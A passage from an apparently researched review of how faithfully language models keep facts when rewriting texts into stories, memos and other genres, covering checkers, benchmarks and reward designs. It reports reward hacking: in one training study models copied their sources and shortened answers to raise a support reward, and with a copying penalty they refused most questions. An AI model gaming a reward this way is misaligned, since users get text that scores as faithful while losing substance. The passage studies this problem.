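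If the judge were equally accurate on stories and summaries, its mistakes would shrink the measured difference between them by a fifth but keep its direction. But a judge that mistakes analogies for errors, as detectors did with the science stories, will be less accurate on stories. If it got 15% of story sentences wrong, the measured error rate for stories would be 18.5%, even with the same true rate of 5%. The study would then show an excess loss of 4.5 percentage points that doesn't exist.

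*Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that some model judges reported too many errors and others too few. Researchers comparing genres should therefore have people check a sample from each and correct each genre's error rate separately.

### Long documents and heavy rewording

Mujahid and colleagues tested how well six checkers handle long sources and reworded summaries. The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its factual accuracy, such as simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, or turning statements into equivalent negatives. A robust checker should give the rewritten summary about the same score as the original.

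All six checkers were sensitive to some of the changes. AlignScore's scores fell sharply for legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation or further shortening. MiniCheck and another checker, UniEval, were among the more stable, but both had trouble with negatives. A rewrite that says "ridership did not fall" can be faithful to a report of a rise, so this weakness could cause the checkers to flag faithful rewrites as unfaithful.

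Some of the lower scores could be correct, because GPT-4o's rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. The researchers checked this only with an automatic entailment test, and Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing often changes how certain a sentence sounds.

The scores also changed with the amount of source context. When AlignScore compared each sentence of a legal summary with single source sentences, the average was 0.36 out of 1, and adding two sentences on either side raised it to 0.64. For the science fiction summaries, which experts had written, MiniCheck's average was 0.11 with single sentences and 0.19 with the wider context, while UniEval's was 0.67 and 0.70. A low score therefore doesn't mean that most of a summary is wrong, and scores from different checkers are not comparable.

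For legal judgments and, less clearly, science fiction, scores were lower for sentences that resembled many parts of the source at once. The evidence for a sentence that summarizes a whole judgment is scattered across many pages. Stories and memos often make such broad claims because they have to tell readers the overall point.

Newer benchmarks test longer sources. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks do not require reasoning over long texts, and builds one from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. *LongNovel* (2026) goes up to about 100,000 tokens, and its summaries of novels contain eight kinds of error, including wrong causes and wrong times. These errors are especially relevant to narrative, since the news stories that Park, Yang and Vaniushkina tested often lost causes. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), checkers now detect swapped names and reversed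 negatives fairly well, but reversed causes, reordered events and altered quantities remain hard to detect reliably.

### Scoring the free-bus story

The Tarnley story shows how much the scoring rules matter. Its opening, quoted earlier, ends with the late buses filling up. Suppose it continues like this:

> When the six months were over, the council added up the results. Every bus in Tarnley had been free from January to June, and ridership was 12% higher than in the same months a year before. Staff had questioned 140 riders, and 63 of them said they had swapped at least one car journey for the bus. But peak-hour buses had run an average of two minutes later than the year before, and the trial had gone 8% over budget. The report did not say whether free fares should stay.

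The full story contains 16 checkable claims.

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported (11) | Every bus was free; this lasted from January to June; ridership rose 12%; the comparison was with the same months a year earlier; staff surveyed riders; there were 140 of them; 63 said they had replaced a car journey; peak-hour buses ran later than the year before; the average delay was two minutes; the trial cost 8% more than its budget; the report made no recommendation |
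| Contradicted (1) | Late buses were filling up by June |
| Unsupported, not licensed (2) | Maureen's car had not moved in weeks; late buses had been half empty all winter |
| Unsupported, licensed (2) | Maureen Tate caught the number 7 on a rainy morning; the driver told her to put her purse away |

*Strict precision* is the share of all claims that the source supports. The adjusted version leaves out the licensed claims:

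strict precision = 11/16 = 0.69

adjusted precision = 11/(16 − 2) = 11/14 = 0.79

The story correctly conveys 7 of the report's 10 facts, so its coverage is 0.70. It omits the petrol prices and the lack of a comparison town, and it misreports evening ridership, which was flat.

Adjusted precision is a fairer measure of the story and depends less on how the claims are split. If a checker counted the rain, Maureen's ride, the bus number, the purse and the driver's remark separately, there would be five licensed claims instead of two. Strict precision would fall to 11/19, or 0.58, even though the story had not changed, while adjusted precision would still be 0.79.

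However, adjusted precision depends on someone deciding which claims are licensed. If an annotator also counted the idle car as licensed, adjusted precision would rise to 11/13, or 0.85. The researchers in the news experiment often disagreed about this kind of decision, so a study should publish both figures and the list of claims it excluded.

Contradictions need to be counted separately from unsupported claims. Both versions of precision penalize the false claim about the late buses and the unsupported one about the winter equally, but the false claim could lead a councillor to cancel or extend an evening service. Coverage has a similar weakness, since it gives the missing comparison town the same weight as the two-minute delays.

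The figures also can't show whether the story did worse than a summary, because the two texts differ in length. The summary quoted earlier covers six of the ten facts in about 50 words, while the story covers seven in about 140.

### Measuring the memo's emphasis

By contrast, the report supports every factual claim in the memo for extending free fares. The memo's other sentence, "The council should extend free fares", is a recommendation rather than a claim about what the report found, so strict precision is 1.0.

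One way to measure emphasis is to have readers divide a total weight of 1 among the trial's benefits, costs and limits, according to how prominent each is in a document.

| | Benefits | Costs | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Memo | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The memo's small weight for limits comes from the size of the survey, which readers can judge for themselves from the figure of 140. The shift of emphasis is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

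shift = ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4

Halving the sum avoids counting the same weight twice, once for the topic that loses it and once for the topic that gains it. A shift of 0 means both documents have the same balance, and 1 means they have no topics in common. Here, 40% of the weight has moved from costs and limits to benefits.

The memo's shift has to be compared with a summary's. If the same readers gave the summary weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its shift would be 0.1, so the memo's excess shift would be 0.3. Readers expect some excess shift in a persuasive memo.

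Separate categories for costs and limits also matter. If researchers merged them into "drawbacks", they would not notice when a memo discussed the overrun at length but left out every limit. Even with three categories, a memo could spend 30% of its text on petrol prices and still omit the comparison town. The measure therefore works best alongside a short list of facts that any faithful version must include. For this report, the comparison town would be first on the list.

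### When people disagree about a story

Automatic scores need human judgements to compare against, but people often disagree about what a story supports. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied summaries of 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. All three annotators gave the same verdict on only 73% of the claims in summaries by language models and 76% of those in summaries by graduate students. The difference is not significant, so the problem isn't specific to machine-written text.

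In one story, strange figures take somebody away. The summary calls them aliens. Many readers consider that a fair reading, while others point out that the story never identifies them. The researchers found four common causes of disagreement:

- a word in the summary has a slightly different meaning from the story's wording
- the summary assumes a minor detail
- the summary skips a step in the chain of causes
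- the summary states outright something the story only implies

Most of the ambiguity came from the summaries rather than the stories. Imprecise wording was the most common cause, and deliberate ambiguity by the story's author was the least common.

To confirm that these features cause disagreement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 add them to some claims and remove them from others. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the claims meant to be clear and 27% of those meant to be ambiguous. The 27% is close to the 25% expected if all three had guessed at random between two labels.

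Subbiah and colleagues suggest rewriting a claim instead of forcing a yes-or-no verdict on it. A model edits the claim until the story clearly supports all of it, and the amount of editing shows how far the original was from being supported. "Aliens abducted her" might become "Strange figures took her away". In a test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full agreement rose from 36% for the original claims to 57% for the rewritten ones, and the share judged faithful rose from 20% to 89%.

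Rewriting was not clearly better at detecting subjective claims than giving Claude a few examples and asking it directly. It had higher balanced accuracy (69% against 66%) but a lower F1 score (0.53 against 0.62). Its main advantage is that the edit shows a reader what was wrong.

These summaries are based on stories, the reverse of turning a report into a story, but the same kinds of ambiguity can arise. One annotator might read "her car had not moved in weeks" as a claim that Maureen gave up driving because of free fares, while another might read it as descriptive detail.

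People agree much more when errors are obvious. In *LongNovel*, annotators saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, and their agreement was 0.902. A model had deliberately inserted many of the errors, so high agreement on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people, or checkers tested against them, will agree about the subtler changes in a real rewrite.

### Round trips

In a *round-trip* check, a model transforms a document and then, in a separate session, reverses the change. If the model lost nothing, the final version should match the original. This check requires no list of claims or human ratings.

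Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used this idea to build DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. They tested 19 models on ten round trips (20 interactions) per document. Each model also received related documents that the task didn't require, as it might in an office.

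The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20 |
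|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Average of all 19 models | – | about 50 |

The three strongest models lost an average of about 25 points by the end. The researchers describe this as corrupting a quarter of the document's content, but that is imprecise because the scores weight some errors more than others. The loss of 3 to 6 points after one round trip is more relevant to somebody who asks for a single rewrite.

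Models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in the next, and these large drops account for over 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly left it in place but got it wrong. A user who checks only whether every section is still there would miss most of the strongest models' errors. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse. But models are improving fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

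Many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 change a document without changing its genre. One splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them again in date order. Another converts the amounts to euros. The ledger keeps its purpose and audience in both cases. The benchmark also requires edits that a perfect model could reverse, but a good story or patient letter leaves things out for its readers' sake. If a story omits the petrol prices, a model can only guess them.

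A round trip can still help assess a genre conversion if researchers score coverage separately. If a model turned the Tarnley story back into a council report, it would probably drop the purse and the rain, so these licensed details would do little harm. The report would probably keep the rising evening ridership, but the comparison town would be missing. The model could also introduce new errors when converting the story back, or use prior knowledge to correct an error in the story, so a person would have to read the story to trace each error to its source.

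Researchers could also ask readers of the story what the council found, much as Holderried's team asked actors what a discharge letter meant. If most readers answered that free fares had caused the 12% rise, the story would have misled them, even if that claim appeared nowhere in it. Researchers could then ask the same questions about a summary of equal length to see how much of the misunderstanding came from the genre.

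## Training and prompting models to keep the facts

Training can make a model's rewriting more faithful, but with a badly designed reward the model mostly learns to copy its source or write less. When researchers rewarded one model for the share of its sentences that its sources supported, the share it copied nearly doubled and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. A reward that gave no credit for copied sentences worked much better. But that result comes from question answering, and none of the studies below compares faithfulness across stories, letters, podcasts and memos.

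### RewriteLM's pass-or-fail test

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RewriteLM*, trained Google's PaLM 2 to follow rewriting instructions such as "make this more formal". The model first imitated 24,384 example rewrites, about three-quarters of which came from Wikipedia's edit history. It then went through reinforcement learning, for which the researchers needed to label rewrites as good or bad without paying people to rank them. A rewrite counted as good only if it passed every test:

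- The source entails the rewrite (a score of at least 0.7), which should catch additions.
- The rewrite entails the source (also at least 0.7), which should catch omissions.
- The rewrite changes enough of the words.
- A shortened text is no more than 0.6 times as long as the source, and an expanded one is at least twice as long.

The third test is necessary because an exact copy passes the first two. The paper sets the minimum at 1.2 changed words per source word, but this may be a misprint, since the human rewrites in its benchmark average 0.71. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of good and bad rewrites, then used its scores to train the rewriting model.

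"RewriteLM" introduced OpenRewriteEval, a benchmark of 1,629 texts with instructions and human rewrites. The trained model changed about twice as many words as ChatGPT, with almost the same entailment scores. But the model was trained to score well on entailment, so human ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 2, five language experts gave it 1.84 for preserving content, compared with 1.78 before reinforcement learning and 1.95 for human rewrites. The gain from reinforcement learning was small, and the experts rated only 80 examples.

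Like other two-way entailment checks, these tests suit light editing better than genre conversion.

### Three rewards in Dr Genré

Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, replaced the pass-or-fail label with a weighted sum of three rewards. Despite its name, the system mostly edits texts within their genre. Its three tasks are correcting an answer using a list of its factual errors, changing the style of a web text, and revising an email after a casual request such as "This email is a bit dry".

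The rewards are for *agreement* (following the instruction), *coherence* (the new text doesn't contradict itself) and *conciseness* (changing few words):

reward = *w*₁ × agreement + *w*₂ × coherence + *w*₃ × conciseness

Conciseness is measured by counting edits. For the other two measures, the model wrote ten versions of each text, a larger model scored them, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst. They chose the weights by hand for each task and compared the result with a version that used the same weights for every task.

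| Task | Agreement | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Style | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Emails | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Same weights for every task | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

None of the three rewards compares the rewrite's facts with those in its source. The agreement reward comes closest in the correction task, where the instruction is a list of corrected facts. The coherence reward depends only on the new text, and the conciseness reward treats a changed fact like any other changed word.

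The results on OpenRewriteEval reflect this. The table includes an earlier Google system trained with a pass-or-fail reward like RewriteLM's.

| Method | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source | Agreement | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.824 | 0.696 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.684 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.648 |
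| Dr Genré, same weights | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.943 | 0.680 |
| Dr Genré, weights by task | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.683 |

Dr Genré followed instructions best, but the system trained on entailment stayed closer to the source. That system also wrote 181 words per text, compared with 101 for Dr Genré, so it had more room to keep content.

In the correction task, Dr Genré was no more accurate than pasting the corrections straight into the text (0.81 against 0.83 on a combined measure of precision and recall). Its output was more coherent (0.64 against 0.41), because pasted corrections often did not fit the sentences around them. With emails, agreement rose from 0.93 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.96 with Dr Genré. A model judge also preferred Dr Genré's emails, but this lead almost disappeared when they came first instead of second.

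Two rewrites that Li and colleagues present as successes show what the rewards miss. In the first, the original answer, about the East Asia Summit, said that the United States had *announced* it would provide $113 million for infrastructure. Nobody had flagged this sentence, but Dr Genré changed it to say that the country *provided* the money. In the second, the original passage explained that the complexity of modern military aircraft led to a kind of detailed flight simulator called a "study sim". The instruction was to move the definition to the beginning, but the rewrite also dropped the words "This led to", so it no longer explains why the genre arose.

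### Enriching stories for a reader

*StoryLens* adds material on purpose when it rewrites chapters of novels for readers whose tastes the researchers inferred from Goodreads reviews. For a reader who likes commerce, the wreck in *Robinson Crusoe* becomes "a repository of capital waiting to be liquidated".

In a pilot study, ten people rated versions of passages from eight books:

| Version | Satisfaction | Fidelity |
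|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| New style | 3.51 | 4.46 |
| New style, enriched with details that fit the story | 4.27 | 4.41 |

The paper describes a modest trade-off between satisfaction and fidelity, but most of the loss in fidelity (0.16 of 0.21) came with the change of style, which barely raised readers' satisfaction. The added details raised satisfaction by 0.76 and lowered fidelity by only another 0.05. With ten raters, such small differences could be due to chance.

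The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning:

reward = predicted satisfaction + 0.15 × length score

The reward model that predicts satisfaction is given the reader's profile and the rewritten chapter, but not the original, so it doesn't penalize a rewrite for changing the plot to please the reader. The only safeguard for the plot is an instruction in the prompt not to add major characters, events or facts unless the source strongly implies them.

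Even so, reinforcement learning raised measured fidelity. *Local fidelity*, mostly the share of the original's characters, settings and relationships that survive, rose from 94.0% to 94.6%. *Global fidelity*, the share of the new chapter's claims that don't contradict the original or the earlier plot, rose from 97.5% to 99.0%. The trained model also beat its earlier version on satisfaction in 80% of comparisons, but the evaluator was the reward model it had trained on. A separate scorer found a smaller gain, from 7.59 to 7.78.

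Any plausible addition counts as faithful under global fidelity, which makes it a lenient measure. The full Tarnley story has a strict precision of 0.69, but only one of its 16 claims contradicts the report, so its global fidelity could be as high as 15/16, or 0.94, if the judge found Maureen's idle car plausible. This leniency is reasonable for a reader of *Robinson Crusoe*, but not for a councillor who wants to know whether people stopped driving.

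### Changing style while holding content fixed

Style-transfer methods aim to avoid this trade-off by separating style from content. One approach is to use a more precise description of the style. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) had a small Llama model rewrite a source text in the style of an example. The model first described the example using *register analysis*, a linguistic method that relates features such as pronouns and sentence structure to the situations in which people use them. In a second version, the model also contrasted the example with the source.

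The table shows the results for making informal sentences about entertainment formal. The meaning score is based on entailment in both directions.

| Method | Judged formal | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 6% | 0.87 |
| One-line prompt to imitate the example | 48% | 0.38 |
| STYLL, which describes the style freely | 55% | 0.28 |
| Register analysis | 35% | 0.58 |
| Register analysis with contrast | 89% | 0.55 |
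| Human rewrite | 92% | 0.88 |

When rewriting informal text as formal, register analysis with contrast scored much higher than the older methods on both style and meaning, but people matched its formality and kept far more of the meaning. When rewriting formal text as informal, stronger style again came with greater loss of meaning. The one-line prompt had the highest style score (87%) but a meaning score of only 0.36, while plain register analysis scored 71% for style and 0.54 for meaning.

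The one-line prompt could also get high style scores by copying content from the example. When the task was to imitate Reddit users, its outputs shared three to six times as many words with the example as outputs from register analysis did. STYLL added details instead. Its versions of a post about a footballer whose club wouldn't sell him called him the "glue" of the team, a description that wasn't in the post.

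The researchers also tried something closer to genre conversion, turning medical abstracts into plain-language summaries. The abstracts had a US reading grade of 12.8. Register analysis with contrast lowered this to 11.5, about the same as the human summaries, but register analysis without contrast raised it to 14.6. The model often described the plain-language example as "technical" and wrote in that style. For this task, the researchers measured how much content was kept by word overlap, which can't show whether the summaries kept the medical findings.

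#### Matching paragraphs as well as sentences

Longer texts create another problem, because changing each sentence separately can break the links between them. Wu and Deng (2025), in *Implementing Long Text Style Transfer with LLMs*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rewrite passages from academic papers in another author's style. Their system works in two phases:

1. It groups similar sentences from the target author's papers into templates, and does the same for whole paragraphs.
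2. It matches each source sentence and paragraph to the closest templates, rewrites the sentences, and then repairs the links between them.

The scores below are out of 10 and average 500 samples.

| Text | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 4.04 | 7.70 |
| Target author's own text | 8.10 | 3.85 |
| Direct prompt | 6.42 | 7.34 |
| Without paragraph templates | 7.62 | 5.91 |
| Full method | 7.39 | 7.04 |

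Adding paragraph templates raised the content score by 1.13 points and lowered the style score by 0.23. The content scale is narrower than it looks, because a perfect copy scores 7.70 and the target author's own text scores 3.85. If those two scores are treated as 100% and 0%, the full method keeps 83% of the content, the version without paragraph templates keeps 54%, and the direct prompt keeps 91%.

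The direct prompt did best on content partly because the models often restyled the opening paragraphs and left the rest nearly unchanged. A faithfulness score therefore needs an accompanying measure of how much the text changed.

### Average or minimum?

Once a system has two scores, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a model writes two drafts of a story:

| Draft | Style | Faithfulness | Equal average | Faithfulness of at least 0.75? |
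|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 | Yes |

An equal average rewards draft A. It teaches the model that it can give up 0.20 of faithfulness if it gains more than that in style. Changing the weights changes the price. If *w* is the weight on style, then

score(A) − score(B) = 0.25*w* − 0.20(1 − *w*) = 0.45*w* − 0.20

so A wins whenever *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.44.

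A faithfulness floor of 0.75 rewards draft B and rejects draft A, however high A's style score. But if style alone decides between drafts that pass, training doesn't reward faithfulness above the floor. A third draft with 0.90 for style and 0.76 for faithfulness would beat B. A floor also provides no training signal when every draft fails, or when every draft passes and only the pass counts. RewriteLM discarded such cases because they provided no pair of good and bad rewrites.

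A *gate* combines the two rules. *DocReward* (2025), which trains models to format documents, always counts a score for matching the original text, but adds the score for structure and style only if the output passes a rule-based check. A similar rule for stories would be

reward = faithfulness + (style, if faithfulness is at least 0.75)

Draft A would get 0.60 and draft B 1.50. The model would always gain from being more faithful, but above the floor it could still trade some faithfulness for style. (The third draft would get 1.66.)

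These rules work only as well as the checker that scores faithfulness. Suppose draft A has ten sentences and the source supports six. The model could raise its score from 0.6 to 0.8 by correcting two of the unsupported sentences. It could also reach 0.75 by keeping all four and copying six more sentences from the source, or 1.0 by deleting everything except one supported sentence. A checker that ignores changes in the strength of a claim would also let the model present the 12% rise in Tarnley as an effect of free fares. The models trained to win over an audience had a similar opportunity to distort facts, because that audience never saw the source.

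### Rewarding sentences the model wrote itself

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that models exploit this kind of reward. They trained models to answer questions at length from supplied passages, and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a checker found supported. Sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was the easiest way to raise the reward. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on one set of questions before and after training.

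| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with the first reward made answers nearly perfectly supported but much worse. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions. Direct preference optimization also increased copying, even when both answers in a pair copied about equally. Zahraei and colleagues used rebuilt preference pairs to make summaries more faithful, which could also increase copying.

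The solution that Pham and colleagues propose is to score each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if at least half of its words are in copied runs of five words or more. It also gets none if the checker accepts it from the question alone, since such a sentence says almost nothing. For the rest, the credit depends on the probability *p* that the passages support the sentence, according to the checker:

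credit = max(0, 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, and 1 at 1. The method then compares each sentence with all the others from the model's eight attempts at the question, so the quality of the rest of the answer doesn't help a copied sentence or hurt a well-supported one.

Across four models and five sets of questions, the training cut the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported by a median of 38%. The number of supported sentences per answer rose by 46%. Coverage of the reference answers rose slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, and two model judges rated the answers about as good as before. The gain doesn't depend on the automatic checkers, because human annotators found it too. They checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

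Models trained with this method declined to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer and declining was better. This drawback matters for genre conversion because models invented the most in legal arguments and podcasts when the source lacked what the genre called for. In those cases, a model should be willing to leave something out.

A story would also need different rules. The harmless scene with Maureen's purse and the false claim about the late buses would both get zero credit, so training would remove both. Copying is also sometimes right. A patient letter should repeat a drug dose exactly, and a story about Tarnley might do best to keep the report's own wording on what its authors could not say.

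#### Linking claims to evidence

Requiring citations makes a text easier to check, but models can exploit the requirement too. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards medical reasoning that cites evidence, and warns that a model could retrieve many observations and attach them all to a claim on the chance that one supports it. Its reward therefore includes a term tied to a limit on retrieval. *DeepWriter* (2025), a system for writing long documents from a collection of sources, requires a citation for every claim and figure, and has the model offer few or no new conclusions. Limiting conclusions suits a report better than a persuasive memo, which has to reach a conclusion.

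Citations don't show what a text leaves out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that combines coverage, measured as recall, with precision and truth in a weighted sum. It compares answers with the model's existing knowledge rather than with a source, but the same formula could use a list of facts from a document.

Another option is to avoid training the writing model against a checker. Catch-n-repair, the method for podcasts, uses its detector only to request rewrites, so the writing model never learns to make errors the detector misses. Prompting for faithfulness has the same advantage, but it made some models' summaries worse.

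### Extracting the facts first

A model that reads a whole document and starts writing decides along the way which facts to include. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, separate the two steps. Their system, which Tencent built to produce training data from Wikipedia, works like this:

1. It extracts single facts from each article, with different prompts for prose, lists, tables and numbers.
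2. It checks each fact against the passage it came from and discards unsupported ones.
3. It gives each remaining fact, with some surrounding text, to a model that writes it up as a summary, a rewrite, a continuation or a question with its answer.

The resulting texts covered 85.1% of the facts in a sample of articles, compared with 73.0% and 77.0% for two methods that rewrite passages directly. The advantage was largest for articles with at least 100 facts, where coverage was 82.5%, compared with 61.2% and 66.5%. Direct rewriting tended to drop minor people and places, rows of tables, and the day or month in a date.

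Extraction limits how many facts the system can keep. In a check of 500 articles, it found 87.6% of the facts, and 94.1% of what it extracted was correct. The system also costs more to run than direct rewriting. Wang and colleagues didn't test readability. They also didn't measure how often the finished texts contained invented details, which is a serious gap because a continuation has to add something.

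Listing facts first can also increase errors. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list facts before writing clinical notes, the notes had more major errors than those it wrote directly from the transcript. The Tencent system's checking step and surrounding text may help it avoid this problem, but nobody has compared the two procedures on the same documents. Splitting a report into facts can also separate a finding from its limits. "Ridership rose 12%" is correct for Tarnley, but if the lack of a comparison town is noted several pages away, the writing model may never receive the two together.

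The Tencent study comes closest to a test across genres because it uses four formats for the same articles. But its coverage figure pools all the texts based on an article, so a fact that appears only in a quiz question counts as covered even if the summary leaves it out. Scoring each format separately for coverage and invented details would show whether extracting facts first helps some genres more than others.
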